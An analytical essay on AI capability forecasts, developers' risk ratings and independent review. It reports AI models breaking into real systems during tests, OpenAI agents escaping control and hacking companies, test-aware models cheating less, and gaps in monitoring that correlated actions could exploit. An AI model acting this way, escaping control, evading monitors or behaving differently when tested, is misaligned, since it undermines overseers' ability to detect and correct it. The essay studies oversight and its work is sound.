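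Part of the gap with executives comes from different definitions of AGI. LEAP's definition required a system on sale to customers that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all the useful tasks in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Hassabis described a system with all the cognitive abilities people have and didn't mention price. An executive and a panellist could therefore give dates years apart even if they agreed completely about the technology.

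### Where outsiders were too slow

In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, little more than a year after the survey.

A 60% forecast that something will happen within 15 years looks worse when it happens in the first 15 months. If the chance had been the same every year, the forecast would imply only about a 7% chance of it happening that early. Experts who expected AI to be better at mathematics in the 2030s than in 2026 should have put the early chance even lower. The most optimistic quarter of the experts gave at least 81% by 2040, but that doesn't show they expected it in 2026 either.

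The panel's forecast for the time horizon was also too low. In May 2026, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success for the Mythos preview, close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert had forecast for the end of the year. This was still the latest result in METR's online record in early September.

Much stronger models came out after that. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses scores on other tests to estimate 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1. That is nearly eight times the experts' year-end median, but METR didn't measure it, so it can't settle LEAP's question. METR changed its tests in November, adding some that would take people far longer, and its report is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

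*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in estimating how long tasks take people could move every time horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, so the Mythos result could be anywhere from about 1.3 to seven hours. The estimated speed of improvement was much more reliable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Specialists have made the same kind of error as the panel. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours at 50% success by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, though that estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra thought the forecast already looked much too conservative, and had underestimated AI progress before.

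### Where outsiders were too fast

Some outsiders overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, included a curve on which the time horizon at 80% success reached four hours by the end of that year. Commenters in a discussion started by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August. METR's longest result was still only 1.5 hours the following April.

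In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes having taken seriously the possibility that models would complete eight-hour tasks with 50% success by August 2025. The task length they reached at that success rate, known as the time horizon, was a little over two hours. Progress had still sped up, with the time horizon doubling about every 135 days in 2025 compared with 185 days in 2024.

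Naam argues that even accurate forecasts of test results overestimate what AI can do at work. He compares the 26.7-hour estimate with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI. He calculates that, at 80% success, the test-based estimate is 133 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 177 times as long as Google's, which puts the internal figures at about 12 and nine minutes. He acknowledges several objections, including that some of the tasks staff set may have been impossible, which would lower any model's success rate. But the difference is so large that a forecaster could greatly underestimate progress on tests while greatly overestimating progress in the workplace.

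### Do the developers' errors look like shading?

Three of the tests for shading are whether a forecaster's errors are mostly in the same direction, persist despite experience, and favour the forecaster.

Forecasts of technical capability have tended to miss by being too early, but there are very few misses to judge from. Musk's and Amodei's forecasts were both too early, which would happen a quarter of the time by chance if early and late misses were equally likely. OpenAI reached its research goal on time by its own account, and nobody in the table predicted that AI would help prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

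Musk's forecasts only partly fit Axios's complaint in early 2025 that AI executives always promise a breakthrough in "a few years", which is near enough to excite people and far enough away for them to forget. In July 2020 he expected AI to be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In December 2024 he said it would surpass any single human by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he moved this to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. He kept giving dates that were too early, but the wait he predicted got shorter. His date slipped by roughly two years in five and a half, whereas a promise that was always five years away would have slipped by the full five and a half.

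Amodei similarly defended his own record in a 2026 interview with Patel, saying that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". If true, that is impressive accuracy for someone who has been forecasting AI since 2019, but it is much less useful to an investor who wants to know whether powerful AI will arrive in 2027 or 2029.

Developers' errors are larger and more consistent when they forecast economic adoption. If Amodei meant everyone's code, his forecast was still too high by more than a factor of two four months after his deadline. The agents Altman forecast made little visible difference to companies' output in 2025. One innocent explanation is that developers see what a model can do months before their customers have worked out how to use it. But investors also value developers on customers' spending, so developers benefit most from forecasting early dates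 for adoption.

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said the industry might be six to 12 months from AI handling most or all of software engineering, Fortune reported. His earlier forecast about code had been hard to score because he left unclear whether he meant what models could do or what companies would let them do. The new forecast had the same ambiguity, so there is little sign that he learned from the earlier one.

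Forecasters can keep erring in one direction without a financial motive. Cotra and the LEAP experts repeatedly underestimated progress on technical tests, though they seemed to have little to gain from it. They may have trusted old trends too much or worried about looking foolish. Executives could likewise repeatedly overestimate the pace of progress while sincerely believing their forecasts.

Hassabis has tended to give longer timelines than Amodei or Musk, and his company belongs to Google, which can pay for research out of its profits. This fits the theory that the need to raise money leads executives to give shorter timelines. But this is a single case, and Hassabis may simply be more cautious.

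Developers' claims about the present are more revealing than their forecasts. When Amodei made his prediction in March 2025, nobody could have known how much code AI would write by September, but by October Anthropic could measure the share at its own company. Within a few weeks, Amodei put that share at "70, 80, 90%" and then called his prediction "absolutely true", and an employee told a conference that the figure was 90%. Redwood Research thought Amodei had only a vague sense of the number and expressed it in a way that favoured his prediction, which would be careless rather than dishonest. Still, all three statements were well above Redwood Research's estimate of about 50%, and Anthropic had the data to check them.

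## How developers rate the risk of their own models

Outsiders can examine how a developer arrived at a rating of "low" risk, although no one will ever be able to judge the rating itself right or wrong. The developer first chooses which dangers to consider and sets a threshold for each. It then picks tests, decides how hard to try to draw out the model's full ability, interprets the results and words its conclusion. A developer that wants a low rating has some room to get one at every step.

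Anthropic's ratings are the best documented. The company published a pilot report in October 2025, a report in early 2026 on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and general risk reports in February and August 2026. METR reviewed at least part of each. It agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion every time, but became more critical of the reasons Anthropic gave for it.

### Which dangers and which models

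Anthropic limited its February report to "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". In August, the list covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz found it odd that the main list omitted cyberattacks, though he understood the argument that they would not be catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic's misalignment category also excludes careless code and honest mistakes. Mowshowitz objected that when OpenAI's agents got out of control that summer, most of the harm was incidental to their goals.

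In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) want developers to report the risk from insiders too, meaning employees or contractors who might steal or misuse a model. They acknowledge that this goes beyond what companies usually do. Each danger a developer leaves out makes the published total look smaller, even if the developer rates the rest honestly. But a developer can have an innocent reason to keep the list short, because the same staff can study three dangers more thoroughly than 20.

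A risk rating also depends on which models it covers. Anthropic's February report covered Opus 4.6 and anything less capable. But according to Delaney and colleagues, an early version of Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, had been available inside the company since February 24. When METR reviewed the report's section on automated research in May, it pointed out that the rating did not apply to Mythos. Anyone who took "very low" as the company's current risk was relying on a rating of models that Anthropic had already surpassed. Anthropic did better in August, when it included Model 2, which it used only internally.

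### Revised thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24. By July 8 the company was using *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect one week before the cut-off date for the August risk report. Mowshowitz describes the new thresholds as more detailed than the simple statements they replaced.

In February Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could "fully automate the activities needed for R&D in key domains", using AI research as a proxy for other fields. In August it asked whether AI could replace its entire research and engineering staff, and whether AI had doubled the pace of AI progress compared with before AI began to help. Anthropic said a doubling would be an early warning of the danger it feared most, a feedback loop in which one year's progress matched a 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold increase in computing power.

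Only the acceleration that comes from AI itself counts toward the doubling. Suppose a company's progress is 2.4 times as fast as it used to be. If extra chips and staff alone would have made it 1.5 times as fast, AI's contribution is a factor of 1.6, and the company is below the threshold. If they would have made it only 1.1 times as fast, AI's contribution is about 2.2, and the company is above it. Nobody can observe how fast the research would have gone without AI, so the people who estimate that speed also decide whether the company has crossed the threshold.

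For new biological weapons, the revised threshold concerns whether a model can "substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such a weapon requires. Mowshowitz thought this was a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that one. If the rest of a threshold stays the same, narrowing the question can only reduce the number of models that cross it. But exact wording also makes it harder for a developer to deny that a model has crossed the threshold, so a narrower threshold can be stricter in practice.

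Mowshowitz no longer takes any developer's thresholds literally. He expects a company to rewrite or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to take precautions with an obviously dangerous model even if it hasn't technically crossed one. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had so far made good decisions about which models to release. But a threshold that a company can rewrite when a model reaches it is a weak commitment, and the pressure to rewrite it will be strongest when the company is waiting to release the model.

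### Tests, and how hard to try

By 2026 most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability had become too easy for its models. In August it introduced CoBench, in which a model has to find the root cause of research problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, and judged that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and the newer Mythos 5 50.3%.

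METR (2026) had tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that it generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview. So two reasonable tests ranked nearly the same pair of models in opposite orders. A developer that can choose between such tests and set the pass mark at 85% or 60% can greatly influence the outcome.

The result also depends on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities, which evaluators call elicitation. They can give the model better tools, more attempts or extra training. A model that completes a dangerous task in 10% of attempts will succeed about 88% of the time if it gets 20 independent attempts and can recognise a success. In the pilot report, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025)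 replied that the model might reliably do hour-long software tasks with a very expensive setup, such as one that took a vote among 1,000 attempts. METR did not think this made Opus 4 dangerous, because few people would pay for such a setup and hour-long tasks were still far below what sabotage would require.

Elicitation takes time and money, so even a disinterested tester will stop at some point. A developer preparing a sales announcement has a strong reason to keep going until it gets the best score it can, but much less reason when a high score would delay the product. METR tested Mythos 5 only briefly, and the tasks were too easy to establish the upper limit of the model's ability. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wrote that a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information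 from Anthropic.

Models can also behave better because they recognise a test. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat for high scores, then gave it coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. The model cheated much less when Anthropic presented the exercise as a test for cheating, and it often wrote in its reasoning that not cheating was the desired behaviour. A developer who saw only that test would have overestimated the model's honesty.

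### A survey of 16 employees

When tests no longer settle a question, a developer can survey its staff. Anthropic based its February rating of the risk from automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why the answers were weak evidence.

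The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. But a 40% chance would be a weak basis for calling the risk very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

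The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The company told employees in the survey that their answers were one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher safety level. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Five of the 16 nevertheless gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But checking only the inconvenient answers distorts a survey even without pressure. Suppose ten of 20 employees believe a model meets a threshold and ten don't, and two in each group tick the wrong box by mistake. The survey correctly shows an even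 split. If the company then questions only the ten who answered "yes", it will find the two who meant "no", and the result will change to eight "yes" and 12 "no".

One of Anthropic's five participants never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold, yet Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model had met it. METR therefore published two versions of its review. The original listed the miscounted answer as a significant issue. The updated version dropped this issue and a minor one because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR recommended the original to readers. In the updated version's summary, METR reported no issues with how Anthropic had presented its evidence and mentioned the missing answer only in a footnote, but an appendix explains the miscount in full.

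METR also objected to the question itself, because AI could speed up AI progress enormously without full automation. AI might do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. Anthropic's argument did not rule this out.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly for reasons that Anthropic hadn't given. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of it doing so. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original February report.

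### What "low" means

Anthropic's August argument about misalignment is unusually explicit. It divides the risk into misalignment the company knows about, unknown misalignment that is present throughout a model's behaviour, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. For each, Anthropic considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would cause, and what share of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm.

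Anthropic mostly describes risk in words rather than numbers, which allows very different estimates. It calls severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour "very unlikely" and says that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting harm. One reader might reasonably take these phrases to mean 1% and 80%, which leaves a 0.2% chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail. Another might just as reasonably take them to mean 10% and 55%, which leaves a 4.5% chance, more than 20 times as high.

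Several of the estimates also depend on the same claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan or act without leaving signs that Anthropic would notice. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The separate arguments therefore provide less protection than they would if they were independent.

Anthropic raised its overall misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents and greater uncertainty, but wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. Mowshowitz noticed that the old rating was hard to reconcile with the report's "low" rating for the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, because the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. He would have been inclined to call the overall risk "medium", but knew of no strict definition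 that would settle the matter.

The vagueness also affects comparisons over time. METR reported Anthropic's February conclusion on automated research as "very low", but quoted a passage from the same report that calls the risk "low for the time being". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the commentary from the day after publication, describes the August rating for automated research as staying at "low", though with less conviction. The rating either rose or stayed the same, depending on which February phrase is used for the comparison.

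### METR's reviews

| Review | Subject | METR's view of the rating | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, "very low" | Agreed | The models might act on bad aims without revealing them in their reasoning |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6, "very low but not negligible" | Agreed | The model might recognise tests, and its abilities had no clear upper limit |
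| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6, "very low" | Agreed, using outside evidence | The staff survey was too weak |
| October 20, 2026 | Misalignment, "low" | Agreed as a best guess | The case against misalignment was far from adequate |
| November 5, 2026 | Automated research, "low" | Agreed | Models may already have crossed the early-warning threshold |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR mostly accepted this, but objected that a model might be able to act on a harmful goal without spelling it out in its written reasoning. METR thought this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4.

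The first review also improved the report before publication. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, and the final version listed nine and three. Some of the final issues were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more issues than the drop in the totals. A developer interested only in a favourable verdict could have left the weak passages alone, since METR agreed with the conclusion anyway.

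METR raised more serious doubts in March 2026. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* cites examples of clearly misaligned behaviour by Opus 4.6, some of which Anthropic's assessment had missed, and concludes that there might be others. The examples did not amount to a hidden dangerous goal, but Anthropic had never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of one. Without such a standard, a developer can describe almost any number of bad incidents as compatible with a safe model.

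METR was also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR expected the model to recognise many of the artificial scenarios in those tests. It wanted predictions about which long tasks the model could do, so that a wrong prediction would expose a mistake in the argument. METR still agreed with the rating, partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

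The review of October 20, 2026, was lighter, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also rated the risk "low" as their best guess, mainly because of the models' limited abilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic is trying to build more capable models, and a rating that depends on what a model can't do will need replacing as soon as one arrives.

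Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. As Mowshowitz describes it, even the public evidence shows large gaps in the monitoring. Automated monitors check only a sample of some kinds of activity, and a second filter removes most false alarms before anyone reviews the remaining alerts. On two of Anthropic's measurements, that filter also removed most of the real problems.

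Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably misbehave repeatedly and get caught at least once. For example, if monitors examine 25% of harmful actions and a filter passes 40% of those to a human reviewer, each action has a 10% chance of reaching the reviewer. Ten independent actions then have about a 65% chance of producing at least one report. If all ten exploit the same gap in the monitoring, the chance could be close to zero.

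In its review of November 5, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had by July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, whereas Anthropic believed that AI had sped up progress by somewhat less than a factor of two. METR's reasons are hard to check because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarised the findings as Anthropic developing AI twice as quickly as the year before. That increase alone doesn't show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because the threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI and measures it against an earlier period.

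METR's judgements that the risk was low and that the threshold may have been crossed are consistent, because Anthropic designed the threshold as an early warning, to be crossed well before a catastrophe became likely. The disagreement still matters, because an early warning is useful only if the company recognises it early.

### Incidents that came to light late

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Mowshowitz, it began looking only after the events at OpenAI.

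The search missed a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) explains that staff found another set of transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. The set included a January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

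The January incident had already happened when Anthropic published its February report and METR wrote its reviews of Opus 4.6, but neither organisation knew about it. It happened in testing, so it does not contradict METR's statement that the public had used the model without major incidents. But the absence of known incidents was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Suppose a dangerous model has an 80% chance of causing an incident in its first few months, and a safe one has no chance. If the company would notice every incident, it is five times as likely to see none with the safe model as with the dangerous one. If it would notice only half of them, it is only about 1.7 times as likely.

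Anthropic's first explanation was also too comforting. In a letter to Congress, the company attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration rather than to "misaligned goals". The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they carried on once they were attacking real systems. The company later retreated from this explanation, as *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts, and Dario Amodei accepted that it could have handled the matter better.

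OpenAI took longer to give a full account of a larger incident. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) says that the company's agents began to break loose internally in May and soon reached the internet. They became much more active online in June and began hacking other companies in July. OpenAI disclosed the problem at the end of July, but the public learned only in August, from METR's investigation, that it was much worse than the first announcements had implied. Yudkowsky and colleagues want the world to stop building such systems, and this shapes how they tell the story, but the dates do not depend on their opinions.

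A company that discloses an incident two months after it happened may have been hiding it, unaware of it, or still investigating it. In all three cases, the published risk rating in force during those months did not account for the incident, so the effect on anyone relying on the rating is the same. To judge the company's honesty, readers mainly need to know when its managers first learned of the incident.

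### Which way the errors lean

Anthropic has acknowledged at least five mistakes that skewed how large a risk appeared, and at least four of them made the risk look smaller than it was. It counted a missing survey answer as a reassuring one. In February it rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low", then changed this to "low" after discovering that it had left some filters off for 11 months. It also missed a break-in when it first searched for them, and it played the incidents down in its letter to Congress.

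The fifth mistake made the risk look larger. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, but later told METR that the experiments were flawed and the model's true score was probably lower. If errors were equally likely to overstate or understate the risk, at least four out of five would understate it about 19% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of bias. METR was also looking mainly for flaws in a reassuring argument, and a reviewer doing that will find more errors that understate the risk.

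Developers are also likely to understate risk unintentionally. A company is more likely to miss a real incident than to record one that never happened, so its count of incidents will usually be too low even if its staff are honest. Its risk rating should therefore include a margin for undiscovered incidents. Anthropic added something like this margin in August, when it chose "low" over "very low".

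The survey's framing, its lowest answer of "below 50%" and the decision to question only the five worried employees all favoured the same conclusion, which is harder to attribute to chance. But Anthropic disclosed the follow-ups when it released the model and gave METR the survey questions, which a company trying to deceive people would probably not have done. It seems more likely that people expected a reassuring answer and checked less carefully when they got one. That would be an error in the belief B rather than a difference between B and the published rating P.

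### Anthropic and the other developers

Other developers' ratings are hard to compare with Anthropic's because they measure different things. OpenAI's High and Critical describe what a model can do, while Anthropic's "low" describes the danger that remains after safeguards, so the same model could be High on OpenAI's scale and low on Anthropic's. Google DeepMind also judges remaining risk, but partly by comparison with other companies' models. xAI's framework contains no estimate of how large the dangers are. Mowshowitz recalls Elon Musk saying that xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety.

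Timing makes the comparison even harder. Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, but people inside the company may have been using it for some time. Delaney and colleagues put this period at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Mythos Preview. They proposed a common template for reports on internal use, partly so that readers could compare companies.

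METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closest to a common assessment. It is a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a company might start operating outside its control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI did not. METR studied all four companies over the same month. The study period ended on March 16, about two months before OpenAI's agents began operating outside its control, so even a good assessment would soon have been out of date.

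Anthropic's mistakes are also the most visible because it publishes the most. If a company never mentions a survey, outsiders can't find a miscounted answer in it. Mowshowitz finished the 186-page August report with a slightly better opinion of Anthropic because it had disclosed alarming facts that it could have withheld. Ranking developers by their known errors would penalize that openness and favor companies that publish a single reassuring sentence.

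The OpenAI incident suggests that Anthropic is not the only developer to discover problems late and describe them incompletely at first. Every developer also has to choose which dangers to assess, how to test for them and how to word its findings, and most have the same commercial reasons to prefer a low rating. But a company that invites METR to criticise its reports may be more careful than one that doesn't, or it may be more confident of the result. Anthropic's record is therefore a better guide to the kinds of mistake other developers might make than to how often they make them.

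## Independent review

METR's staff found weaknesses in Anthropic's risk reports that Anthropic had either missed or left in. Norway and the United States have used independent reviewers for much longer to check forecasts made by people who want to build roads or weapons. The effect of those reviews is easier to measure, because a finished road or weapon has a final cost to compare with the forecast.

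### Norway's two reviews

In 2000, after a series of expensive overruns, Norway's Ministry of Finance began requiring an outside check on the largest state projects. The rule now covers most projects expected to cost more than about 1 billion kroner, including roads, railways, public buildings and military equipment. A project goes through four steps:

1. The responsible ministry studies the problem and compares several options, one of which is to build nothing.
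2. Outside consultants review that study before the Cabinet chooses an option. Norway added this review in 2005.
3. The agency in charge plans the chosen option in detail and estimates its cost.
4. Consultants review the plan and make their own cost estimate before Parliament approves the money.

The consultants work for private firms that compete for Ministry of Finance contracts. The state pays them, and a firm may not review a project it helped to plan. The consultants cannot stop a project, but their reports are normally public, so people can see when politicians ignore a warning.

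The second review produces a range of possible costs. Parliament usually sets the budget at a figure the project has an 85% chance of staying within. The agency gets a lower target, often one it has a 50% chance of meeting, and needs permission to spend the rest of the budget.

Knut Samset, Gro Holst Volden and Morten Welde, who have studied the scheme at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, found that about four in five projects finished within the budget Parliament had approved. Only 14% of the transport projects that Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied avoided an overrun, but the comparison favours Norway because its budgets include a reserve. If a road has a 50% chance of costing more than 1 billion kroner and a 15% chance of costing more than 1.2 billion, raising its budget from 1 billion to 1.2 billion raises the chance of staying within it from 50% to 85%, even though the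 estimate is no better. Better evidence for the scheme is that overruns and savings have roughly balanced around the lower target, as they should if the estimates are unbiased.

The scheme works less well early in a project. Welde and James Odeck found that the estimated costs of Norwegian road projects grew much more before Parliament approved a budget than afterwards, as Eliasson also found in Sweden. The second review gives Parliament a realistic price, but by then local politicians may have promised the road to voters and the agency may have spent years planning it. The 2005 review was meant to help, but it has to rely on rough early estimates.

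### The Pentagon's second estimate

The US Defense Department has employed cost analysts who are independent of its weapons programmes since 1972. A 2009 law, the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act, moved them into a new office, Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE). The Senate must approve its director, who reports to the defence secretary. Before a major weapon enters full development, and again before production, CAPE either makes its own cost estimate or reviews one by a military cost agency outside the programme. Its analysts can use the programme's records and contractors' reports of what earlier weapons cost. Taxpayers pay the analysts whether or not the programme goes ahead.

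An independent reviewer can expose the shading in a forecast, P − B, but will often share the promoter's honest error. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that independent estimates tended to be closer to the final cost than the programmes' own, but were often still too low. The Sentinel nuclear missile, whose cost rose by 81%, had an independent estimate when the Pentagon approved its development in 2020. The analysts had no reason to want a low figure, but the design of the launch sites was too immature for anyone to estimate their cost accurately.

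Officials can also ignore the second estimate, since the law requires them to consider it but not to budget for it. In 2006 Pentagon analysts estimated that Future Combat Systems, an Army plan for a network of new vehicles, drones and sensors, would cost between $203 billion and $234 billion. The Army kept its own estimate of about $161 billion. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009, so neither estimate could be checked against a final cost.

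The analysts eventually had more influence on the F-35 fighter programme. In 2008 a team they led concluded that the aircraft would need more time and money than its managers admitted, and a second review the next year agreed. In February 2010 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, replaced the head of the programme and adopted a slower, more expensive plan.

### What a reviewer needs

A review is most useful before the promoter and the approver have committed themselves. The reviewer also needs the promoter's data, and pay that the promoter can't cut off. Neither Norway's consultants nor CAPE's analysts can stop a project, but both report to people who can. An AI developer's reviewers usually report to the developer and the public, so their influence depends much more on what they are allowed to publish. If a reviewer would notice a shaded figure 60% of the time but could tell readers in only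 half of those cases, the chance of detection, p in the shading formula, would be 0.3.

Somebody also has to check how accurate the reviewers are. The Norwegian researchers compare reviewed estimates with final costs, and the Government Accountability Office does similar work in the United States. Without such comparisons, nobody can tell whether a reviewer is usually right or just agreeable.

### From testing models to working inside companies

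Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 this way. Anthropic gave METR ten working days of access to the model, an interview, and scores on 212 benchmarks. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

The evaluation group Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late. A model may cause harm inside the company developing it long before release, and the danger depends partly on how the company monitors the model. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

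METR's pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published in May 2026, addressed some of these problems. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' unedited reasoning, and had no right to approve the public report. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

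The companies kept some power over the pilot. Any of them could withdraw silently until it approved the release of its private information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also admitted that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The four companies METR named all stayed in, but a public report that they could leave without explanation may look more reassuring than the full evidence would justify, because a company with something to hide has the most reason to leave.

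Anthropic went further in October, when it announced employee-like access for a METR team that would publish its own risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes reported that the team's six members worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require the team to redact some sensitive information but cannot veto its reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

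### OpenAI's four assessors

On September 12, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms of access vary, and some are much narrower than Altman promised.

Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), says they work under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can disclose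 the refusal, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will publish which requests for further access OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Of the bodies in these arrangements, that committee comes closest to Norway's Cabinet, because it would receive the whole report from someone outside the company.

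METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. METR can choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's work looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

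| Review | Staff and length | What the developer controls | What reviewers can still disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company pilot | One month's activity at each company | Silent withdrawal, redactions | Conclusions, and redactions METR considers highly relevant |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Redactions | Conclusions, and whether they depend on redacted evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Redactions, confirmation of employees' remarks | Refusals to confirm, and the effect of redactions |
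| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Choice of staff, redactions, results on internal models | Refused requests, and redactions that affected its conclusions |

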